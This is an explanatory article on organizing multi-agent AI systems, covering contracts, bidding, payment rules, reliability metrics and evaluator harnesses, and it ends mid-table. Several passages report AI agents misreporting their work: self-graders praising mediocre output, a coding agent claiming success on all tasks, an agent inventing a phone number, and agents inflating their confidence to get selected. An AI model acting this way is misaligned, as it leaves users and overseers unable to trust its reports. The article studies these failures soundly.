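# Contracts and institutional rules in organizations of AI agents

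## What a task organization is and what reliability means

A task organization is a set of AI agents in different roles that together deliver one result. An agent is a program, today usually running on a large language model, that chooses and takes actions towards a goal. It might read files, run code or fill in a web form, and then decide from the outcome what to do next. One agent can do all of this alone, but developers often divide the work between several. They then have to settle the same questions as any firm, such as who does which piece of work and who decides that it is finished.

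Comparing agent systems with firms is useful, but the match is loose. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison. Management sets a firm's goals and contracts shape the incentives, whereas in an agent system the user or provider sets the goals and a reward function takes the place of pay. A central design question in the paper is whether the gain from using several specialized agents outweighs the extra failures caused by poor coordination.

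### Planner, worker and evaluator

The planner turns a request into a specification or a set of subtasks. The worker, which some developers call a generator, executor or contractor, carries out a subtask. The evaluator, which can be an agent or an ordinary program, decides whether to accept the delivered work.

An engineer at Anthropic built an organization of this shape to write web applications. Its planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification, and its worker built the features one at a time. Its evaluator clicked through the running application as a user would, scored it, and rejected the work if any score fell below a threshold. The engineer kept the evaluator separate because agents that graded their own work tended to praise it, even when a person could see it was mediocre. The separate evaluator was also lenient at first, but the engineer found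 that making it sceptical was far easier than making the worker critical of itself.

Suppose a clinic asks a task organization to move 10,000 appointment records from its old software to a new system and to publish a booking page. The planner splits the job into reading the old database, matching its fields to the new ones, copying the records and building the page. Workers take the subtasks. The evaluator counts the records, compares the fields and makes a test booking.

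Some of the old records also contain free-text notes from receptionists, such as "do not phone at home". Nobody at the clinic thought to mention these notes in the request, and the new system has no field for them. If a worker copies the names, dates and phone numbers but drops the notes, the counts will still match and the booking page will still work, but some weeks later the clinic will phone a patient at home who had asked it not to.

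### Contracts and institutions

A contract is an explicit agreement about what one agent must deliver to another, what limits apply, and how the delivery will be checked. It binds particular parties for one task. For example, the clinic's planner and a worker might agree that the worker will copy all 10,000 records without writing to the old database, and that the evaluator will compare the two databases field by field. The contract is fulfilled once the evaluator accepts the records. Each testable condition in a contract is called an acceptance criterion.

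An institution is a set of standing rules, with records and enforcement, that apply to whichever agent fills a role. "No worker may delete patient data without a person's approval" is an institutional rule if a permission system blocks unapproved deletions and a log records each attempt. The rule covers the migration, next month's billing job, and any worker the clinic brings in halfway through.

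Contracts can be exact because someone writes them for the job at hand. Institutional rules have to be more general, but they can cover matters that nobody foresaw when they wrote the contract. A standing rule that workers carry over every free-text field unless a person tells them otherwise would have saved the phone notes, even though neither the clinic nor the planner had thought of them. However, a clause that the planner copies into every contract works much like an institutional rule once something enforces it.

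### Reliability, capability and alignment

Reliability here means the share of tasks on which the delivered result meets the user's actual need. If a hundred clinics order the same migration and 85 get a system they can safely use, the organization is 85% reliable, even if its evaluator approved all hundred. In that case, the other 15 are false acceptances, meaning wrong work that the evaluator approved.

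Engineers have an older and stricter definition of reliability: how likely a system is to do its job for a set length of time, in stated conditions, without failing once. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) explain that this definition fits agents badly because it assumes a clear notion of failure, a known distribution of demands and a bounded set of operating conditions. An agent can produce a result that looks acceptable but breaks an unstated constraint, as happens with the clinic's notes. The demands on it are open-ended, and its operating conditions change as people update the software and data around it.

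Rabanser and colleagues measure four aspects of an agent's behaviour separately from its average accuracy: consistency over repeated runs, robustness to faults and rewording, predictability (whether the agent's confidence matches its success) and safety (how bad its failures are). This use of "reliability" is narrower than the share of needs met, but it helps to show how a good average can mislead.

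Capability is what a system can do at its best. Researchers often measure it with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The corresponding measure of reliability is pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. If an agent has a 60% chance of success on every task and its attempts are independent, its pass@5 is 1 − 0.4^5, or about 99%, while its pass^5 is 0.6^5, or about 8%. Another agent might have the same average accuracy because it always solves 60% of tasks and never solves the rest. Its pass@5 and pass^5 would both be 60%. A clinic could use the second agent by learning which tasks not to give it, but this wouldn't work for the first agent, which can fail on any task.

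Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task of two benchmarks, one of general assistant work and one of simulated customer service. The models spanned 24 months of releases, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Over that time, accuracy rose a good deal, but overall reliability rose only a little, and barely at all on the assistant tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The evidence is limited, because the study used only two benchmarks with one agent design each, and the customer-service set had only 26 tasks after faulty ones were removed. Still, the result is a reason to be wary of inferring reliability from a high score.

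Alignment here means keeping to the constraints of the system's developer and its user. A system can deliver what the user needs and still break those constraints. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller volunteered a booking number. The caller was the right person, so no harm followed, but the same shortcut would let in anyone who guessed a booking number. Rabanser and colleagues also note that an agent can be consistent and well calibrated while pursuing goals at odds with what the user intended.

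### Why the comparison needs equal computing

An organization of agents nearly always uses more computing than a single agent. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) points out that K agents exchanging messages for T rounds make roughly K × T model calls, while one agent answering once makes a single call. If the organization performs better, the cause may be its division of labour or the extra calls. Extra calls can help even without an organization, since one can ask the same model a question several times and take the most common answer.

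Whether debate among agents appears to help depends on what it is compared with, as figures that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi takes from experiments by Choi and colleagues show. Over 14 pairings of model and benchmark, a single run was right 67.0% of the time, five agents that debated their answers reached 71.5%, and a plain vote over five separate answers reached 74.7%. Debate therefore scored 4.5 points above a single run but 3.2 points below the vote. The vote also took less computation, because it used the answers that the five debaters had given before the debate began.

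So the proper comparison is with a single-agent baseline, the best result one agent achieves with the same tools and total computing budget. This baseline includes repeated runs of one agent combined by a fixed rule, such as a vote, because no run receives another's output.

Working out an equal budget takes some care, since agents in a debate also pay to read one another's messages. If each agent reads its peers' latest messages in every round after the first, the debate costs as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as this number of separate answers:

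KT + (T − 1) × K(K − 1) × r

Here r is the fraction of one answer's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. With five agents, two rounds and r = 1/2, the result is 10 + 10 = 20. For a fair comparison, that debate should therefore be compared with one agent given 20 attempts.

Two systems can rarely have exactly equal budgets, because they can match on tokens and still differ on time or money. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes a one-way rule instead. If a baseline that uses no more resources does at least as well as the organization, there is no gain from coordination. Researchers can claim a gain only if the organization beats a baseline that uses at least as much. Anthropic's web-application test does not meet this second condition. The full organization's game worked and the lone agent's did not, but the organization cost over 20 times as much, and the lone agent never had that budget.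 On questions that require several linked facts, *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports that single agents matched or beat organizations when both had equal reasoning budgets.

### Why long tasks are fragile

Suppose a task has n independent steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and nobody repairs mistakes. The whole task then succeeds with probability p^n. If p is 99%, a 10-step task succeeds about 90% of the time, a 100-step task about 37%, and a 500-step task less than 1%.

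In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the formula to find how many steps a task can have before its success rate drops to a chosen level s, which is ln(s)/ln(p). For a success rate of one half, that gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%, so cutting the error rate to a tenth allows tasks about ten times as long.

If an agent migrated the clinic's 10,000 records one by one and got each right with probability 99.99%, the chance of a flawless migration would again be about 37%. On average, one record would be wrong. Whether that ruins the job depends on the error, since a misspelt street name does less damage than a lost note about phone calls. In practice, a worker would probably write one script for all the records, so the steps would not be independent. If the script ignored notes, it would lose all of them. Different agents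 can also make the same mistake. If the worker and the evaluator run on the same model, both may overlook the notes. Correlated failure means that agents fail on the same cases more often than they would if their failures were independent.

Experiments also contradict the assumption of a constant p. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number attached, and asked them to keep a running total as the words arrived one at a time. All but the smallest models got the first step almost perfectly right. Yet within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes. The researchers then planted errors in the record of earlier turns, and accuracy on later turns fell further as the number of planted errors rose. Models that reason at length before answering were largely unaffected by the planted errors.

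Evidence from longer and more varied work suggests the opposite. In an analysis by Gus Hamilton, the risk of failure fell over the course of a task for every model. Ord accepts this analysis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, and in February 2026 he withdrew his earlier claim that a constant risk per minute of human working time fitted the results fairly well. He had made that claim in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), using data from the research organization METR on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering. Under a constant risk, doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success.

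Hamilton's curve can be written as 0.5^((t/T)^k), where t is the length of the task and T is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The risk of failure is constant when k is 1, but estimates of k cluster around 0.6. With k at 0.6, an agent succeeds on about 35% of tasks of length 2T, compared with 25% under constant risk. On tasks shorter than T, however, it succeeds less often than under constant risk. For 99% success, tasks must be about a 70th as long as T under the constant-risk model and less than a thousandth as long under Hamilton's curve. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and allows tasks 20 times longer at the 99% level. Ord concludes that the data are not yet enough to determine how long a task agents can do with 99% reliability, the standard that much useful work needs.

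Some of the falling risk may also be an artefact. Ord warned in 2025 that pooling easy and hard tasks makes risk appear to fall even when it is constant within each task. When agents break down also varies by field: *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents with physical or simulated bodies that fail after a few actions, while web agents cope with similar numbers of steps. So p^n shows why small error rates matter on long tasks, but it predicts a particular agent's success rate poorly. The formula also leaves out repair, which is the main reason to add an evaluator. Repair depends on knowing what remains to be done, and *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) reports that agents often lose track of the requirements and the work they have already completed.

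### Closed and open-world tasks

A closed task is one that a program can fully check. For example, a short script can check whether a worker has copied 10,000 records so that every name, date and phone number matches the original. In an open-world task, nobody can list all the relevant conditions beforehand. The migration the clinic actually wants is open-world because it has to preserve whatever the staff have come to rely on in the old records.

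Most measurements of agents come from tasks near the closed end. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue that these measurements can overstate what agents do in practice, since a task precise enough to grade automatically is also precise enough to train for. The measurements can also understate it when an agent fails because of an incidental obstacle such as a login puzzle. They propose adding a small number of long, real tasks and having people read the agent's logs afterwards. Such tasks usually have no simple pass mark, and judging them takes expertise and time.

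In their first trial, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it forgot where it had stored some credentials. The run cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on development and nearly all the rest on checking whether Apple had finished its review. One success under favourable conditions is evidence that the agent can do the task, but, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't establish how reliable the agent would be in practice. The agent also invented a phone number for Apple's review form, which was discovered from the logs and would have been missed by a test that checked only whether the app was on sale.

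Similarly, the clinic's evaluator can establish that every field in the new system matches the old one, but the contract doesn't include enough information to judge whether the clinic can safely use the result. For that, the evaluator would also need to know what the receptionist meant by "do not phone at home" and whether the new system phones patients automatically.

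## Awarding tasks by bids and paying for results

The clinic's planner has divided the migration into subtasks and now has to find a worker for each. Several agents may be able to copy the records, at different prices and with different skill, and the planner can choose among them by asking for bids. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) sets out the messages this requires, for networks of computers that had to share out a problem without a central controller. The computer that gives out a task is its manager, and the computer that carries it out is its contractor. These roles last only as long as the task, and a computer can manage one task while working as contractor on another. In the clinic's organization, the planner is the manager and the workers are contractors.

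### From announcement to report

The manager first broadcasts an announcement containing a short description of the task, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid must include, and a deadline. Smith's example is a simulated network that maps vehicle traffic. A manager without sensors announces that it needs signal data from a certain area. Only computers with sensors in that area may bid, and they must give their position and list their sensors. Each compares the announcements it has received and sends a bid to the nearest manager shortly before the deadline. The manager then picks a set of bidders that covers the area with a suitable mix of sensors.

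The award message contains the data the winning contractor needs to begin. The contractor can split the task further and announce the parts, which makes it the manager of those subcontracts. It can send interim reports, and it sends a final report with the result. The manager can end a contract early, and the contractor then stops work and ends its subcontracts. If a contractor breaks down, its manager can detect the failure and announce the task again.

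Bids are binding in Smith's protocol, but losing bidders hear nothing, because rejections would have added many messages. A later standard from FIPA (2002), an association of companies and universities working on software agents, adds explicit rejections. The manager sends a call for proposals, and each agent either proposes terms or refuses. The manager accepts or rejects each proposal, and automatically rejects any that arrive late. Acceptance commits the agent to the task. At the end, the agent reports whether it finished or failed.

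Neither version tests whether a bid was accurate or the finished work is good, and neither sets a penalty for breaking a commitment. Smith let the programmer decide how a manager ranks bids and processes results, which was reasonable for a traffic network whose computers all served one purpose and only had to report their positions and sensors. Language-model agents are harder to compare. *COALESCE* (2025), a study of outsourcing among such agents, notes that their tasks have uncertain outcomes and that a single number cannot capture their skills.

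### Three bids for the clinic's records

Suppose the clinic's planner announces the copying job and asks bidders for a price and a chance of success, meaning the chance that the clinic can safely use the result. Three agents, Alder, Birch and Cedar, submit bids. Each asks only for what the work will cost it. The clinic values a safe migration at $1,000 and an unsafe one at nothing, and it pays the price either way. Its expected gain from a bid is therefore $1,000 times the chance of success, minus the price.

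| Bidder | Price | Stated chance | Gain as stated | True chance | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | $200 | 95% | $750 | 65% | $450 |
| Birch | $120 | 80% | $680 | 75% | $630 |
| Cedar | $60 | 60% | $540 | 58% | $520 |

The planner sees only the price and the stated chance, so it gives the job to Alder, the worst choice of the three, even though every message followed the protocol.

A bidder knows more about its own ability than the manager does, a problem economists call hidden information, or adverse selection. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), a model of labour markets for AI agents, suggests that the problem will be large for newly introduced agents, because the public has little experience of them.

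Hidden action, or moral hazard, arises after the award, when the manager cannot see how the contractor works. Suppose Birch reaches its 75% chance of success only by comparing the copied records with the originals, which costs it $30. Without this check, the chance falls to 60%. If the price is fixed, Birch saves $30 by skipping the check, and the clinic loses $150 in expected value.

### Auctions, payment by result and withdrawal fees

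An auction can remove the reason to misstate a price. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) proposes a standard case as a test for language-model agents, in which the agent that values an item at 90 should win it and pay the second-highest value, 65. An agent's bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays if it wins. When agents bid to do work, the lowest bidder wins and receives the second-lowest price. Cedar would get the clinic's job and receive $120. Asking for more than $60 could not have raised that payment, and asking for more than $120 would have lost Cedar a profitable job. This works if the bidders do not collude and differ only in cost, but the clinic also cares about the chance of success.

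The planner can deal with both by tying the payment to the result. It awards the job to the bidder with the highest stated gain. If the migration succeeds, it pays the winner $1,000 minus the second-highest stated gain. If the migration fails, the winner has to pay the clinic that second-highest gain. Let V be the clinic's value for a success, p the winner's true chance, c its cost and S the second-highest stated gain. The winner's expected profit is then

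p(V − S) − (1 − p)S − c = (pV − c) − S

The term in brackets is the winner's true gain from the table, so a bidder can expect a profit only if its true gain is higher than the next bid. The only extra jobs it can win by overstating its chance are ones on which it should expect to lose money. With the bids in the table, Alder would win the job and lose $230 on average. If all three bidders stated their true chances, Birch would win and make $110.

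This rule works only under demanding conditions. Alder has to know that its true chance of success is 65%, since an agent that sincerely believes its chance is 95% will still bid 95%. Alder must also be able to pay $680 after a failure. And the clinic must be able to recognize a failure, which it may not do until it has phoned the wrong patient.

Payment by result also gives a worker a reason to make an effort the manager cannot see. Birch's check costs $30 and raises its chance of success by 15 points, so a bonus for success has to be at least $30/0.15, or $200, to make the check worthwhile for Birch. If the evaluator passes half of all wrong work, skipping the check lowers Birch's chance of acceptance by only 7.5 points, and the bonus has to be at least $400. A weak evaluator therefore makes good work more expensive, and workers may also neglect whatever it does not measure.

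A withdrawal fee discourages contractors from accepting a job and then dropping it for a better one. If replacing Birch halfway through would cost the clinic $80, an $80 fee means Birch leaves only when the other job is worth at least $80 more to it. A lower fee would let Birch leave for a gain smaller than the clinic's loss, while a much higher one would keep it on the job even when everyone would gain from a switch. The fee also has to be smaller than what a worker expects to lose by submitting bad work. Otherwise, a stuck worker is better off submitting something and hoping the evaluator passes it.

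### How well agents predict their own success

An honest bid is useful only if the bidder can forecast its own success. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines the relevant forecast as the probability that the whole task succeeds, given what has happened so far. Whether the current step is correct matters less, because a long task can have many valid routes.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, collected such forecasts for 100 difficult software repairs. One agent did each repair, and separate agents running on the same model estimated its chance of success. Some estimated before work began, knowing only the task and the existing code. Others estimated after seeing the finished repair, and some of these were told to look for bugs first.

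| Model | Actual success | Forecast before work | Forecast after work | After hunting for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

If these models had bid for the repairs, a planner that relied on the average forecast made before work would have chosen Gemini 3 Pro, which succeeded least often. The forecasts made after work, which correspond to a contractor's report that it has finished, were hardly more reliable.

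More recent measurements show the same bias. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to forecast their success on two sets of command-line tasks before taking any action. On the easier set, the forecasts exceeded actual success by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, 22 for Tmax-9B and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B. On the harder set, all the models lowered their forecasts, but not by enough, and the gaps grew to 15, 24 and 41 points. Because the error differs so much between models, a planner can't correct for it by subtracting the same amount from every bid.

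The planner can correct each model's forecasts against that model's past results. Kaddour and colleagues did this with the forecasts GPT-5.2-Codex made after the work, and the average gap between stated and actual success fell from 42 points to 1. But this correction doesn't make the forecasts better at separating good work from bad. In random pairs of one successful and one failed repair, the successful repair had the higher forecast only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Forecasts made before the work did slightly better for all three models, at 53% to 64%, though with 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance. So the planner can learn that a model succeeds about a third of the time, but the forecasts are little help in predicting which jobs will fail. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) is somewhat more positive, finding that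 stated confidence is useful for ranking cases but must be recalibrated before it can be used as a probability.

A manager might also use forecasts during the work to decide whether to end a contract early. Kaddour and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through a task to 17% at three quarters. It dropped about as much on repairs that succeeded as on those that failed, so the forecast was a poor guide to when to stop.

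Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found the opposite trend on another set of software repairs, where the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked. Barkan and colleagues questioned the working agent after each action, whereas Kaddour and colleagues had another agent read the record of the work. The two studies also used different models and tasks, so it's unclear which difference explains the disagreement. Most of the OpenAI models that Barkan and colleagues tested did get somewhat better at telling success from failure during the work.

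### What happened when researchers offered payment

Barkan and colleagues also offered models a series of nine contracts for small programming tasks. A model could accept or decline each contract, and it earned $1 for a success and lost $1 for a failure. The money was hypothetical, and the model saw a running total. The researchers chose tasks so that each model could solve about half of them. On average, a model that accepted every contract would therefore earn nothing, while one that accepted only the tasks it could solve would earn 50 cents per contract offered.

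Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its losses. By the fifth contract it was accepting about half of the offers, and its profits rose. It had become more cautious, but had barely improved at telling which tasks it could do. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour over the nine contracts and roughly broke even. All the models chose more or less rationally given their own forecasts, so they did respond to the payments. But the forecasts were too high, and stayed too high even after repeated failures. One limitation is that the researchers had to switch off the models' private reasoning, since a model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its forecast.

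In that experiment, a model gained nothing by overstating its confidence. Competition for a job changes this. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six agents search for documents and a coordinator accept the two with the highest stated confidence. They fixed each agent's answer and initial confidence, then asked for its confidence again under different payment rules. When the agents learned that selection brought a reward, their stated confidence rose by 22 points on average, and 96% of those eligible raised theirs above the cutoff.

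An obvious response is to pay for accurate forecasts as well. Zhou and colleagues used a rule that pays 1 − (r − y)², where r is the stated chance and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that believes its chance is q maximizes its expected payment by stating q. If it overstates by d, it loses only d², which is tiny when d is small. Selection, by contrast, brings its whole reward at once. Overstating therefore pays whenever

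b > ηd²

where b is the reward for selection and η is the weight on accuracy. With η at $1,000, an agent that believes 65% and states 75% gives up $10, so any selection worth more than $10 makes the exaggeration profitable. In the experiment, this rule cut the average rise in confidence from 22 points to 7, but 52% of agents still crossed the cutoff.

The remedy is to take back the reward for selection, so that only accuracy affects what an agent earns. Zhou and colleagues tested this rule and a version that also charges each agent for the value lost when it displaces a better candidate. The agents had a calculator that gave the expected payoff of every possible statement. With it, 75% of agents crossed the cutoff when the researchers paid for accuracy but left the selection reward in place. Taking back the reward reduced this to 2%, and adding the displacement charge reduced it to 1%.

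These rules work only if the platform knows exactly what selection is worth to an agent. When Zhou and colleagues misstated that value by 5% in a simulation, the coordinator's choice matched the one it would have made with honest forecasts only 47% of the time under the version with the displacement charge, and about 15% of the time under the simpler version. Someone also has to check a random share of the answers, including those the coordinator did not select. And the rules only get an agent to state what it believes, so they would not change Alder's bid if it honestly believes its 95% figure.

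A planner can tackle that error by correcting the bids itself. In Zhou, Leonardis and Feng (2026), in *Agora*, a planner splits a question into subtasks and asks each available model how confident it is of solving them. The system adjusts the answers using data on how often such claims have proved right on similar tasks. It then computes each model's bid as

p^γ − βC

where p is the adjusted confidence, C is a combined measure of price and delay, γ is a number up to 1 that shrinks differences between high confidences, and β sets how much cost matters. The models receive no payment, so nothing in the design rewards them for honesty.

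On 30 competition mathematics problems, Agora scored 93.3%, compared with 89.5% for the stronger of its two models working alone. On a broad set of exam questions, it scored 71.9% against 68.1%. On subproblems in scientific programming, the scores were nearly equal, at 44.4% and 44.2%, and Agora did worse than a simpler method that asks the cheaper model several times and uses the stronger one when the answers disagree. Its designers suggest that the correction didn't work there because it was trained on data from competitive programming, not scientific code. The mathematics result is weak evidence, because one problem is worth 3.3 points and the single model's score came from an outside evaluation. Agora also makes extra calls to plan and to collect bids, so some of its gains could come from the additional computation.

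### When the worker no longer exists

A penalty deters someone who will be worse off after paying it. A worker that the planner starts for one task and then deletes has no money and no later jobs to lose. It may still respond to a penalty described in its instructions, as agents did to imaginary dollars in work by Barkan and colleagues. But that response depends on how developers trained the model, and if the worker doesn't respond, nobody can collect the penalty.

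Reputation has the same weakness. Suppose a worker can save $30 by skipping a check, makes $20 profit per job, and has a 50% chance of getting caught and losing all future work. If δ is the probability that it gets another job after each one, its expected future profit is $20 × δ/(1 − δ). The check is worth doing only if half of this profit is at least $30, which requires δ to be at least 75%. For a worker that exists for only one task, δ is zero, so it has no future profit to lose. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* describes reputation both as discipline for agents and as information for employers, but if workers are discarded after one task, reputation can only serve as information. The payment rules of Zhou, Zhang and colleagues likewise assume that the population of agents persists from one round to the next.

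In many task organizations, one company runs the planner and all the workers. Instead of holding an auction, it can test each model on past jobs and assign work based on the results. Smith's protocol allows a manager to award a task without bids when the right contractor is already known. The company can also avoid telling its agents that a confident answer will get them selected.

If the clinic hires workers from outside, it should hold the company that operates them accountable. The company chose the model and its instructions, has money to refund, and will want further business. It can post a deposit before the work starts and pursue its own suppliers if one of them caused the failure. If a worker subcontracts part of the job, the company that took the clinic's contract should still answer for all of it, because the clinic didn't choose the subcontractor.

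Each combination of model version, instructions and tools should have its own track record, since all workers started from the same combination have much the same abilities. An update can make the track record out of date, and a company can escape a bad track record by offering the same worker under a new name. The clinic can protect itself by testing an unfamiliar worker on a few hundred records before giving it 10,000. To claim a refund, the clinic also has to show that the work was wrong, which is hard if the two sides never agreed whether the receptionists' notes were part of the job.

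## Agreeing on what counts as done before work starts

Before the work starts, the clinic and its worker have to agree on what the evaluator will check, to avoid a dispute over the receptionists' notes. Asking the worker afterwards whether it has finished is a poor substitute. In *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026), one general coding agent reported success on every task, but manual checks confirmed only 57% of those successes.

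A written agreement also helps several workers keep track of one job. *Contract-Coding* (2026) describes agents that write parts of a program in parallel from a shared contract. When the researchers removed the contract, functional success on a small aeroplane game fell from 100% to 65%, mainly because the agents forgot some of the parts. This result comes from a single game, built with a model from 2024.

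### Negotiating the criteria

In Anthropic's web-application organization, the worker and the evaluator agreed on a contract before each piece of work. Rajasekaran (2026) explains in *Harness design for long-running application development* that he added this step because a line in the specification such as "users can edit levels" is too vague to test. (A harness is the software around a model that starts the agents, gives them tools and passes their files along.) He had told the planner to describe the product without technical details, because a wrong detail would spread to everything built on it.

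The worker built the application in stretches called sprints. Before writing code for each sprint, it proposed what it would build and how to verify it. The evaluator reviewed the proposal to make sure the worker would build the right thing, and the two exchanged files until they agreed.

After the sprint, the evaluator checked each of the contract's criteria in the running application and inspected the server and the database. It also graded the work on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality, and one low grade was enough to fail the sprint. The worker then received a list of the faults.

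Rajasekaran tested the harness with a one-sentence request for a program that lets people make simple retro video games. The planner turned this into 16 features spread over ten sprints. The contract for the third sprint, which covered the level editor, had 27 criteria. Here are three criteria from the run that the work failed:

| Criterion | What the evaluator found |
|---|---|
| Dragging the rectangle tool fills an area with the chosen tile | Tiles appeared only where the drag started and ended |
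| The user can select and delete the point where a character appears | The delete key needed two settings, and a click made only one of them |
| Other software can reorder the frames of an animation | The server tried to read the word "reorder" as a frame number and returned an error |

The evaluator's reports were specific enough that the worker could fix these faults without investigating further. The full run took six hours and cost $200, compared with 20 minutes and $9 for one agent working alone. In the lone agent's version, characters appeared on the screen but did not respond to the controls. The organization's version was playable, although a character could sink into a platform and one level had a wall too high to jump.

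The comparison used one run of each kind, judged by the person who had built the harness and knew which was which. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the contracts, because the lone agent lacked a planner and an evaluator as well as contracts, and had a much smaller budget.

### Making the evaluator enforce the contract

Even with clear criteria, the evaluator was lenient. In early runs, Rajasekaran saw it find real faults, dismiss them as minor, and approve the work. It also tended to test only the obvious uses of a feature, so it missed subtler bugs.

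To correct this, he read the evaluator's logs for verdicts he disagreed with and rewrote its instructions to deal with those cases. After several rounds he found its grading reasonable, though it still missed bugs in features that took many clicks to reach. The clinic could do the same by having a receptionist review the evaluator's verdicts on a first batch of records.

*Multi-Paradigm Agent Interaction in Practice* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system, in which one agent drafts a contract and an evaluator scores the draft from 0 to 1 before work starts. The contract lists deliverables, success criteria, a technical approach, risks and a plan. At first, the worker and the evaluator shared one conversation with the model, which made the evaluator more lenient and raised its scores of finished work by 0.12 on average. Giving the evaluator its own conversation removed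 the bias.

The evaluator also contradicted itself when it reviewed drafts. It often gave a draft 0.8, the score needed for approval, but marked it as not approved. Wang and colleagues decided to use only the score, which made the decisions consistent but turned each of those refusals into an approval.

If the two agents still disagree after three rounds, the latest draft goes ahead anyway. In the five trial tasks that Wang and colleagues report, three drafts passed immediately, and a fourth passed after the evaluator noticed a missing step for making charts. The fifth never reached the passing score of 0.8 and went ahead with 0.78. Five cases reported by the system's designers are too few to show that the review improves the finished work, but it can catch omissions like the missing chart step.

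### Dropping the sprint contracts

Each part of a harness makes up for something the model can't do reliably alone, so a better model can make that part unnecessary. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran began removing parts of his harness one at a time to see which ones still mattered. He had earlier cut many at once, but the results got worse and he couldn't tell why.

He first removed the sprints, along with the contracts negotiated for each one. He kept the planner, because without it the worker started building straight away and produced an application with fewer features. He also kept the evaluator, but had it check the whole application after each round of building instead of each sprint.

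He then asked the simpler harness for a music production program that runs in a web browser. The run took 3 hours 50 minutes and cost $124.70:

| Phase | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 5 minutes | $0.46 |
| First build | 2 hours 7 minutes | $71.08 |
| First check | 9 minutes | $3.24 |
| Second build | 1 hour 2 minutes | $36.89 |
| Second check | 7 minutes | $3.09 |
| Third build | 11 minutes | $5.88 |
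| Third check | 10 minutes | $4.06 |

The checks came to about 8% of the cost. In the first, the evaluator found that users could not drag pieces of sound along the timeline and that the instruments had no control panels, although the specification called for both. In the second, it found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything. So the evaluator still had an agreed standard, which was now the planner's specification. The evaluator couldn't judge how the music sounded, because the model cannot hear.

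Rajasekaran concludes that an evaluator is worth its cost when a task is beyond what the current model can do reliably alone. This is plausible, but the music run provides little evidence about the value of sprint contracts, because it used a different model and task from the game run and he again judged a single result himself.

*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports a more systematic comparison that tested the parts of a harness separately. The parts that helped most kept a record of progress, required explicit evidence or improved the decision to try again. Adding a wider search for solutions raised agent calls per software task from 1.1 to 5.7, while the score fell from 73.0 to 71.4.

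### Letting the planner write the checks

The planner can also write the criteria itself, in a form that a program can run. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems*, built a system called VeriMAP that does this for every subtask. It works as follows:

1. The planner splits the task into subtasks and records which ones need the results of others. For each subtask it writes an instruction, names the inputs and outputs, and adds checks. Some checks are short Python programs, and others are written instructions for a model acting as judge.
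2. A coordinating program takes the subtasks in order. It gives each worker its instruction and the earlier results it needs, but not the overall task.
3. The evaluator runs every check on the worker's output. If any check fails, the worker gets the error message or the judge's explanation and tries again, up to a default limit of three attempts.
4. If the worker runs out of attempts, the planner receives a record of the failure and writes a new plan, and work restarts from the beginning. By default, the system gives up after five rounds of planning.

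Xu and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a competition problem about this equation:

(1 + a)x⁴ + x³ − (3a + 2)x² − 4a = 0

The problem is to find the real values of x that are never a solution, whatever the value of a. Solving for a gives a fraction whose denominator is zero at x = 2 and x = −2, so the worker gave both as the answer. But at x = −2 the numerator is also zero and the original equation holds for every a, so only 2 is correct.

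A model that judged the work without a specific check accepted both x = 2 and x = −2. VeriMAP's planner had written a check that substitutes each proposed value into the original equation. At x = −2 the equation becomes 0 = 0, but at x = 2 it becomes 16 = 0, which no value of a can satisfy. The check therefore failed, and the worker corrected its answer on the next attempt.

Xu and colleagues tested VeriMAP on five sets of tasks. MultiHopRAG has questions that require facts from several news articles, HumanEval has short programming exercises, and BigCodeBench-Hard has harder programming tasks. GSM8K has school mathematics problems, and Olympiads has competition problems. The test sets had 500 tasks each, except HumanEval, which had 164, and BigCodeBench-Hard, which had 74. The planner ran on GPT-4.1 and the workers on the cheaper GPT-4o-mini. The planner could not see the tests the researchers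 used for scoring.

| System | MultiHopRAG | HumanEval | BigCodeBench-Hard | GSM8K | Olympiads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
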